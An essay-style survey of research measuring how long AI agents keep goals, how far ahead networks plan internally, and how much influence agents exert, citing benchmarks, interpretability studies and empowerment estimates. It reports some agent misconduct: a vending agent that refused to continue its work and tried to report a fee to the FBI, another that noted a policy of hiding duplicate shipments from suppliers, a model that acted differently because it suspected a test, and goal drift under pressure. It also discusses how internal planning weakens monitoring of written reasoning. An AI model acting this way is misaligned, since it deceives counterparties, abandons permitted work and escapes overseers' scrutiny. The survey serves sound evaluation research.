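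An investigator can estimate the probability that a goal survives each summary by running the agent many times and having someone read the last summary. If the goal and its deadline are still there in 49 runs out of 100 after 14 summaries, the probability per summary is 0.49^(1/14), or about 0.95. The losses stop compounding if the scaffold copies the original instruction into the context every time. This is an easy fix for a goal that someone has written down, but it doesn't preserve intentions the agent forms along the way, such as a promise to call a driver back.

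Files last longer than summaries, but a file helps only if the agent opens it. In a simulation where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran a vending machine, it wrote a long summary of each day into its notes and never read them again. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which reports this, suggests that the writing may still have helped it to reason. Many memory systems search for notes that resemble the current text. *ProMemAgent* (2026) explains that this can fail when nobody asks a question, because the present situation has to serve as the search query and may be only indirectly related to the note. For example, a manager mentions on Monday that the customs broker will be away from Thursday. When a customs enquiry arrives on Thursday, it doesn't mention the broker's absence, so the search may not find Monday's note.

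### Remembering to act

Most benchmarks of long-term memory test whether an agent can answer questions about facts spread over many earlier conversations. Such a test can show that the agent can retrieve the information, but the agent can infer from the question that the information is now relevant. To pursue a goal, an agent has to remember it and act on it without that prompt. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment prospective memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) divides it into forming the intention, retaining it, starting to act on it and carrying it out.

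*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether language-model agents remember to do errands when they are due. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game in which psychologists give people errands to remember during an imaginary week. The agent goes through 80 steps over seven simulated days. At each step it must choose how to continue an everyday activity, such as making breakfast, and decide whether any of its 81 errands is due. Some errands depend on the time ("take asthma medication at 21:00") and others on an event. The agent can't see the clock or its email unless it checks them, and the menu of actions mixes real errands with decoys.

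The score, F1, penalises both forgetting and acting at the wrong moment:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

An agent that does 50 errands on time, misses 31 and acts wrongly 10 times scores 100 / (100 + 10 + 31), or 71%.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight set-ups. Without any aids, the models averaged 60.0%. Keeping a to-do list raised this to 62.8%, and letting the agent switch on periodic reminders to check for news raised it to 65.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with the optional reminders. Much of the average gain from optional reminders came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without it, the gain shrinks from 5.1 points to about 1.5. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes made things worse, because the agents more often did errands that weren't due, about 61 times per simulated week compared with 25 without reminders.

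The errands most relevant to persistence are those that the agent hears about on one day and has to carry out on a later one. The models completed 50.0% of these with optional reminders, 44.6% with no aids and 37.5% with the to-do list. With only seven such errands and eight models, these percentages represent 28, 25 and 21 successes out of 56. The differences are too small to be good evidence, but the low success rate in all three conditions is harder to dismiss.

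*PM-Bench* appeared in July, and *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) has since reported a record score on it. The record came from adding a separate store that holds each intention in a structured form. With this store, even small models beat the best published results for large ones.

### A retention test

The bicycle exporter could test its own agent in a copy of the booking system. It tells the agent to send the insurer a code when container 31 clears customs, and nobody mentions the instruction again. In different runs, the investigator has the container clear after one, five, 14 or 30 summaries, while the agent continues its ordinary bookings. The agent's persistence for this intention is the shortest delay at which it sends the code in fewer than half the runs.

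Each run can test only one delay, because asking the agent about the code reminds it. Asking after the chance to act has passed, though, helps show why the agent failed. Suppose that after 14 summaries the agent sends the code in nine runs out of 20, but can state the instruction afterwards in 17, including those nine. In the other eight, the agent still had the instruction in its memory but failed to notice that it was time to act, which a better summary wouldn't fix.

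The test needs some controls. If the agent fails even when it gets the instruction a minute before the container clears, the problem is ability rather than memory. If it sends the code in runs where nobody gave the instruction, its successes in other runs are not evidence that it remembered. In some runs the firm should also cancel the request on Wednesday, to test whether the agent drops the goal when it should. Current agents struggle with changes of plan. No set-up in Liu and Gabriel's experiments handled more than 47.2% of the errands whose instructions had changed.

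As well as counting days, the investigator should count the summaries, new sessions and intervening work, because these gradually weaken a goal. An agent that someone pauses for a month and then restarts with the same context has lost nothing.

### Goal drift

An agent may remember its instruction and still gradually stop following it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and it then traded shares over a series of simulated quarters. Some shares served this goal and others served the rival goal of making a profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

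The main drift score compares a test run with an undisturbed one:

drift = share of budget spent on the goal when undisturbed − share spent on it in the test

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission companies when left alone and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. The researchers set negative values to zero.

In one experiment, an agent spent 30 quarters receiving emails and news articles that pressured it to change course but never ordered it to. The four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when the goals were reversed. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

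In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters and filled over 90,000 tokens of context. Across the models, agents failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

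Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift because the instruction is so far back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and the agents drifted much less. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with nonsense, and the models grew more likely to go wrong as the nonsense accumulated. They think models imitate the pattern of behaviour in their context, but they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If they are right, three days of sending containers to another port under a temporary order would threaten the delivery agent's original goal more than three days with nothing to do.

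*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, these models hardly drifted over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over partway through a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, with the transcript of that drift in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the stated goal.

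This is close to what happens when a provider updates a model in the middle of a job. The new model may be more reliable than the old one when it starts afresh, but it inherits the old one's record, including its bad habits. In a harder version, with a temporary phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell what their predecessor had bought.

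Some of the measured drift may reflect confusion about the instructions rather than a change of goal. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held. Results also varied considerably in a second setting, a hospital emergency room, so a drift score from one simulation may not apply to another.

Menon and colleagues also tried reversing the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 quarters, while leaving its past behaviour in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting mostly switched. A test that measured only how long a goal lasts would score the first two highly, though they may again have been imitating the past behaviour in their context.

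### Running a business for a year

Experiments on drift last a few dozen steps and include a planted rival goal. Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep going for thousands of steps when nobody is trying to divert it. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that tests of buying and selling usually end with a transaction, whereas a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards.

In Backlund and Petersson's original *Vending-Bench*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and restock. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes and databases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. The model's worst run ended with $476 and no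 sales.

The collapses usually began with a small mistake. An agent would read the expected delivery date in an email, assume the goods had arrived that morning, and get an error when it tried to put them in the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but Sonnet declared the business closed, tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused to continue. In another run, o3-mini began typing out its tool requests in the wrong format and continued for about 1,300 messages.

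Backlund and Petersson argue that these breakdowns don't come from running out of memory. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the context window filled up and the day sales stopped. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, before its window filled on day 111. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.8. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that a full window causes failure, because an agent that does less each day takes more simulated days both to fill its window and to stop selling. Better evidence for their conclusion is that Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window had filled. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window also did worse than those with a smaller one.

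Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The company, which also made the first version, added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders. GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 results with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. In the first version, every model stopped selling or wound down early in at least some runs. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline.

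For these models, lasting the year is no longer the main difficulty, but they still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. The remaining gap has more to do with skill at finding suppliers and haggling, so the final balance is a poor measure of persistence. For example, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the year that it was taking a test, placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth. The date of the last sale and the number of actions per day would be better measures of whether an agent kept at its goal.

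A simulated year also takes much less time than a real one. The clock moves forward when the agent uses a tool, and most runs of the first version took five to ten hours. The benchmark tests whether an agent keeps a goal over thousands of decisions, but not through the outages, staff changes and model updates that a real year would bring.

The notes that help an agent keep a goal can also preserve bad methods. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it recorded in its notes a policy of hiding the duplicates from suppliers. An agent that reads such a note months later may follow it without reconsidering whether doing so is honest.

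Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five companies, with $1,000 per company and no human help. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's companies made eleven sales between them but lost about $203 each, according to the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. When every company loses money, ranking them by profit favors the agent that does the least.

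### Whether persistence in files belongs to the agent

All of these agents rely on a file outside the model to store the goal and on a scheduler, a program that starts the agent at set times. A sceptic could say that the persistence therefore belongs to the file and the scheduler, and that the model only reacts to the text it receives. Results on *PM-Bench* give this view some support, since adding a store of intentions allowed small models to outperform much larger ones.

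People rely on notes too. The person who ran the vending machine for Backlund and Petersson wrote down suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Someone who would miss a dental appointment without her diary still intends to go to the dentist. And having notes isn't enough to carry out a plan. Liu and Gabriel's agents kept to-do lists and still missed most of the errands that ran from one day to the next.

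This reply is convincing for a diary, because its owner chose to write in it, looks at it and corrects it when plans change. It is less convincing for a scheduler that repeats the full instruction to the delivery agent every morning. The agent may be reliable, but the scheduler stores the plan. The agent never has to keep the goal for more than a day, so a run of 200 days would be 200 one-day tests.

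The investigator can find out which case applies by interfering with the agent's memory, as in a perturbation test. On Tuesday, the firm deletes the agent's reminder about Friday, or changes the deadline in its notes to the following Friday while leaving the original email in its inbox. If the agent notices and repairs the damage, it is maintaining the goal, and its files are part of how it does so. If it works to the wrong date, the goal lasts only as long as somebody else keeps the file correct. The firm should run the retention test with and without these aids and report each result, for example five days with the notes and the morning message, two days with the notes alone, and three hours with neither.

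## Measuring how many steps ahead a network plans internally

An agent can keep a goal for five days without working out what has to happen on the fifth. When the exporter's delivery agent books its lorries on Monday, it may have reasoned back from Friday that the lorries must leave on Wednesday, because the containers have to be at the port by Friday and the customs papers take two days. Or it may book on Mondays because the clerks in its training text usually do. Either way, it would make the same bookings and get the same time horizon. Its behavior would differ in an unusual week, when the habit no longer suits the deadline, but an investigator can't test every unusual week. Researchers therefore also look inside the network to measure its planning depth.

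### What counts as planning

A future step counts towards planning depth if the network represents it internally and changing that representation changes what the network does now.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why the first requirement isn't enough. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer could probably predict many later numbers from its internal activity, but the task needs no planning. A language model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is". Removing that representation would stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" comes next whatever the capital is, so the representation doesn't influence the present choice.

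Their simplest example of real planning, with a depth of one word, is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest models in the open Qwen-3 family always chose "a". The version with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and did worse when the researchers switched off the activity that represented the planned word.

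Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a similar test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a model as planning only if suppressing its representation of a future token changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the future token from the output. If the suppression works only when applied immediately before the future token appears, they call the behavior improvisation.

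### Probes and patching

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers train a probe to read one piece of information from them, as Arghal and colleagues did to reconstruct the grid. To look for future chess moves, for example, they run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations **h** at one layer, and fit a matrix *W* and a vector *b* so that

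*p* = softmax( *W***h** + *b* )

gives the move that comes later a high probability. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.) If the probe also works on new positions, the activations contain information about the later move.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses its information about future steps. Researchers run the network on two inputs that lead to different futures. They then repeat the first run, but copy in some activations from the same place in the second. If the output shifts towards that of the second run, the copied activations influence the output.

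A toy network with two activations shows why both probing and patching are necessary. Activation *a* is 1 if the port has free slots today, and *b* is 1 if the port will close on Friday. The network books a slot whenever *a* = 1. A probe can read Friday's closure from *b* with perfect accuracy, but changing *b* never affects whether the network books, so the network isn't planning for Friday. A different network might book only when both *a* and *b* are 1, and otherwise wait for a cheaper lorry. Patching its *b* from 0 to 1 on a day with free slots would make it book.

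Each method can mislead in other ways. A flexible enough probe can memorise the answers, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with a control. Patching can miss information that the network stores in several places. An intervention can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. In one of Nainani and colleagues' suppression experiments, the model wrote little but the word "the". They left such cases unclassified because a broken model gives no evidence about planning.

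### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose network normally guides a search through possible sequences of moves. The studies below examine the network alone, which plays well even without the search. It learned by imitating the moves the search favored, so it could have learned only which moves tend to be good in which kinds of position.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found evidence that the chess network Leela internally considers future moves. They chose puzzles that Leela solves and that are hard to judge without considering later moves. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that disrupted Leela's choice of move but had little effect on a weaker network. Then they patched Leela's activations from the altered position into its processing of the original,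 one square at a time. Leela's choice of first move was unusually sensitive to patching the square where the third move would land, which is Leela's next move after the opponent's reply.

They also found attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between positions, that carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting just one of these links made Leela noticeably less likely to choose the right first move. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. Together, these results meet both requirements for a step two moves after the current one.

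Two is a lower limit, because the researchers chose which move to look for. Nainani and colleagues criticize earlier work in general because whoever designs the probe usually fixes the distance in advance. To find where planning stops, an investigator has to test one distance after another until the effect disappears. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) did some of this testing and found that both the probes and the patching gave weaker results for more distant moves. Its probes could also read the opponent's moves accurately, although patching the squares involved had little direct effect. It's hard to see how a player could choose a third move without considering the second, so the patching may have missed something here.

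Even a plan that meets both requirements may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have played at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles under the same selection criteria. In the puzzles where Leela dropped the right move, the future moves were still readable, and interfering with them still lowered the right move's probability. Leela's separate estimate of who would win also favoured the right move in 97% of these cases.

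Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safety. When they steered the network against that preference, it played the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. An agent that plans three moves ahead but usually follows a habit will behave much like one that doesn't plan ahead, so an investigator should report how often the plan determines the choice as well as how many steps the plan contains.

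*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) suggests that networks don't use deeper layers to plan further ahead. Litman studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at any chosen rating. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the computation behind certain tactics between 0.5 and 0.9 layers deeper, out of eight layers. But the shift was about the same for puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves.

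### Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one move to the next, to play the game by trial and error.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that this network stores its plan much like a map. Some groups of its activations, called channels, each form a grid that matches the board. In a channel for "right", a high value on a square means that a box will go right when it reaches that square. The researchers could therefore read the plan without training a probe. Some channels predicted moves more than ten steps ahead. If two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stored the second push until the first was over.

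The network builds these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and erases the end of a path that runs into an obstacle. Although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend a path.

The researchers also tested whether the network uses the plan. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more of them. In a separate test, rewriting the channels for box movements made the network switch to an action the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of cases.

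This is probably the clearest case of planning inside a network, but it doesn't quite establish a planning depth of more than ten. The erasures removed near and distant steps together, and the rewriting targeted the network's next action. Researchers could measure depth by changing only the part of the map that concerns a distant push, such as the twelfth, and checking whether the first push changes.

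### Rhymes and code

In a language model, a step is usually a token. The best-known evidence of planning comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Nainani and colleagues recount that representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, six tokens before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, so the plan was shaping the whole line.

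Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes, but they found no planning, because the representations of "habit" made a difference only at the last word. Someone reading only the two poems could not have told which model had planned.

The same small model did plan ahead on some programming tasks. Of 60 short tasks it solved, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to write "1", the index of the second element, eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

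Studies of larger samples disagree about how common such planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found it in all 23 open models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights. They altered the activations at the end of a couplet's first line to resemble activations from lines with a different rhyme. One model's second line then changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

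Ma and Rui (2026) reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Where's the Plan?*, which tested models of up to 70 billion weights. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But patching those activations changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in 63% of completions (interval 48% to 78%). The other models hardly used the information at the line break and still relied on the last word of the first line.

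Much of this disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. All of the models Maar and colleagues tested responded to changes at the last word of the first line, but that word contains the rhyme sound, so a model that only looks back at it when producing the rhyme would respond too. At the line break, Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's result.

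It is harder to tell whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had each model finish what was left. The models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen ran a related test on Qwen-3 and found that a line written for a new rhyme made that rhyme no more likely than the original line did. But they were still steering the model towards the new rhyme during the test, which left less for the line's wording to contribute, so the test could have missed a small effect.

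Ma and Rui's work also shows that an investigator who patches too few attention heads can easily miss a plan. Patching any one head at the line break in Gemma-3-27B had no measurable effect, and patching the three heads most focused on the rhyme word had almost none. Patching five heads changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

Rhymes are a favourable case because the position of the planned word is roughly set in advance. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from token frequency. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also found that the signal for future tokens in Llama and Qwen models drops sharply with distance. Nearly all this work uses open models, because patching requires access to a model's activations, so it provides little evidence about how far ahead the strongest models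 now in use plan.

### Tasks that need a known number of steps

Another approach, which works even for models whose internals researchers can't inspect, is to set a task that a model can't solve without looking a certain number of steps ahead. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length running out from a centre. The model sees a list of links and the point at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. Suppose the branches are C–7–2–9 and C–4–8–5, where C is the centre, and the target is 5. The links at the centre don't show whether 7 or 4 leads to 5, so the model has to trace the links from 5 to 8 to 4, or search outwards from the centre, before it can answer 4.

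A small network trained from scratch could solve branches of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could solve five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 could solve seven with examples in its prompt. When models could write out the intermediate steps, they learned to solve graphs of twenty steps, the most tested, in only 20 training updates.

A model counted as managing a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4 may still fail often at seven steps.

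Models also seem to be limited more by what they discover during training than by what they can carry out. Models trained on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, but the best model trained on five-step graphs could handle eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to search at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed easy and hard cases.

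### Answers without written reasoning

Real questions don't have a known number of steps, but researchers can still measure how hard a question a model can answer without writing anything down first. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, measured this as a time horizon, based on how long the work takes people. It estimated a time horizon of about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that time horizons double roughly every 373 days.

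Progress has since been much faster. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the tests on a newer OpenAI model ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It estimates that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At the earlier doubling time, even the rise from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken about 2.4 years.

The new figure depends heavily on assumed results for imaginary benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to fit a sensible curve. The direct estimate was 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Using three imaginary benchmarks of 4, 8 and 16 hours instead gave an estimate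 of 43 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was also very uncertain, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

Results on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret. On chess puzzles, accuracy rose from 34% for GPT-5.5 to 78% for Astra. On a task that requires following a chain of up to ten lookups, it rose from 63% to 100%. That task differs from the star graphs, but the result suggests that the seven-step figure for GPT-5.4 is already out of date. On sudoku, accuracy rose only from 25% to 31%.

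These times don't measure planning depth. A question may take a person twenty minutes because it needs many steps, or because it needs one fact that the model has memorized. But the results matter to anyone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning. Xu and colleagues argue that models that can plan only a few steps internally will have to write out any complex plan, where a monitor can see it. This argument weakens as models become able to work out more internally.

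The text a model writes may also help it reach an answer without revealing how it did so. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute.

### When the plan is written down

Maar and colleagues call a plan implicit if it exists only in a model's activations, and explicit if the model writes it out. An explicit plan can count towards planning depth if the investigator is measuring the whole delivery agent, which includes its context and files. If the investigator is measuring a single forward pass, a plan written earlier is part of the input instead.

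A written plan still has to meet both requirements. Anyone can check whether it includes a future step by reading it. To test whether that step guides the agent's choice, the investigator can edit the text, much as a researcher patches activations. Suppose the agent writes on Monday that it needs customs papers by Wednesday, and then chooses a lorry for Tuesday. The investigator changes "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in the plan and wherever else the date appears in the context, then runs the agent again from that point. If it chooses the same lorry regardless of the date in the plan, that step isn't guiding the choice. As a control, the investigator should also reword the step without changing its meaning, since a model may react to any unfamiliar wording.

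This test is necessary because a model may make a decision first and write the plan afterwards. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In the twenty-step star graphs, by contrast, the models probably did use the written steps, because they couldn't find such long paths without them. It is therefore best to report planning depth with and without writing as separate figures.

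### Converting steps into time and distance

Planning depth is measured in steps, the size of a goal is measured in distance and time, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. A chess move may take three minutes in a tournament and a week in a postal game, but Leela's activations for the same position would be identical.

The number of steps also depends on how the investigator divides the plan. The table shows a hypothetical plan the delivery agent wrote on Monday and the results of editing each step.

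| Step in the plan | When | Where | Does changing it alter Monday's bookings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the lorries | Tuesday | Warehouse | Yes |
| Collect the customs papers | Wednesday | Customs office, 15 km away | Yes |
| Deliver the containers | Friday | Port, 60 km away | Yes |
| Get the bicycles into shops | November | Abroad | No |

The agent's planning depth is three. The last row doesn't count, even though the agent wrote it down. If the investigator counts loading each of the forty containers as a separate step, the depth becomes 42, but the plan still reaches only to Friday and the port. The date and place of the furthest step that affects the present choice are therefore more informative than the number of steps, and the investigator should report them along with that number.

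Abstract steps make the step count an even less reliable guide to distance. A doctoral student may spend the morning in an archive because she wants to finish her thesis and then apply for a job in another country. Her plan has two steps and spans several years. A chess player who calculates ten moves ahead has five times the planning depth, but the plan covers one board and perhaps half an hour. The student hasn't worked out the thousands of smaller steps in "finish the thesis", and she doesn't need to yet. One could test whether that step is guiding her by telling her that the university has cancelled her degree and seeing whether she still goes to the archive.

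## Measuring influence on the future with information theory

The delivery agent can plan as far ahead as Friday without affecting what happens that day. If a dispatcher reassigns every lorry on Thursday, whatever the agent has booked, its choices on Monday make no difference at the port on Friday. An investigator therefore also has to measure the agent's influence. They can use information theory to do this without knowing what the agent wants, by calculating how many bits of information its actions carry into the future.

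### Mutual information and channel capacity

The mouse on ice from the causal test, which ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, is a convenient example. Suppose it chooses each side half the time. An observer who can't see the choice has no idea where the mouse will end up. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

For two equally likely squares, the entropy is 1 bit. Once the observer learns which side the mouse chose, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy falls to 0.81 bits. The reduction is the mutual information between the choice *X* and the final square *Y*:

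*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

Here *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains when the observer knows *X*. The mutual information would be 1 bit without ice, and zero if the mouse slid left or right equally often regardless of its choice.

Mutual information also depends on how the mouse chooses. If the cheese is usually on the right and the mouse always goes right, the observer already knows the choice and learns nothing from seeing it. The mutual information is then zero, although the ice hasn't changed. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the maximum over every way of choosing:

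*C* = max *I*(*X*; *Y*), over all *p*(*x*)

For the mouse, choosing each side half the time gives the maximum, so the capacity is 0.19 bits. Engineers use the same quantity to work out how much data a noisy telephone line can carry.

### Empowerment on a grid

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied channel capacity to agents. They wanted a measure of control that would work equally well for a bacterium, a chimpanzee or a person with a bank account. Counting the available actions isn't enough, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They defined *n*-step empowerment as the most information that a sequence of *n* actions can carry about the state that follows:

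empowerment = max *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *S*ₙ), over all *p*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)

Empowerment is easy to calculate when nothing is random. It equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a survey also called *Empowerment*.

For example, an agent on a grid might be able to move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put, at each step. In 10 steps it has 5¹⁰ possible sequences of actions, or almost ten million, but many of them end in the same cell. On open ground, it can reach every cell whose horizontal and vertical distances add up to 10 or less. There are 2 × 10² + 2 × 10 + 1 = 221 such cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 221, or 7.8 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, it can reach only 21 cells, 10 in each direction plus the one where it started, so its empowerment is 4.4 bits.

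Walls have the same effect in less regular spaces. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, depending on where the agent started. Those figures correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells, compared with 61 on open ground.

In the original definition of empowerment, the later state is whatever the agent's sensors register. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can push a box around a grid. Standing near the box raises the agent's empowerment only if the agent can sense where the box is. This definition makes sense for an animal deciding where to go. But an auditor also needs to know about effects the agent never notices, so the later state in an audit should describe the world itself.

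### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

It is impractical to list every state that an agent on the web could reach. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment, from records of what agents did. It is the information that one action, chosen as the agent normally chooses, carries about a later state:

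effective empowerment = *E*[ log₂ ( *P*(*s*\* | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*s*\* | *s*) ) ]

Here *s* is the present state, *a* is the action, and *s*\* is the state a random number of steps later. Suppose an agent is on a login page. If it types the right password, it has an 80% chance of being in the administrator's panel a few steps later. The chance is 20% when averaged over everything it might have typed. Typing the right password and then arriving in the panel contributes log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits, to the average.

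Counting how often one state follows another goes wrong with text because the same state can be described in many ways. For example, "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two different states. The method therefore uses a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

A network then learns to pick out the later observation that followed a given moment from a batch whose other observations come from elsewhere. It does this once with only the present observation and once with the action as well. Each time, it gives the true later observation a score, which rises with how much more likely that observation is than usual. The difference between the two scores, averaged over many moments, estimates how much information the action adds about the later observation. The technique is called contrastive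 because the network learns by comparing the true observation with false ones.

Both scores also contain errors that depend on the present observation and the action. Subtracting one score from the other cancels these errors only if they are equal on average, which isn't guaranteed when the number of false answers is limited or training is imperfect. Estimates can therefore be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

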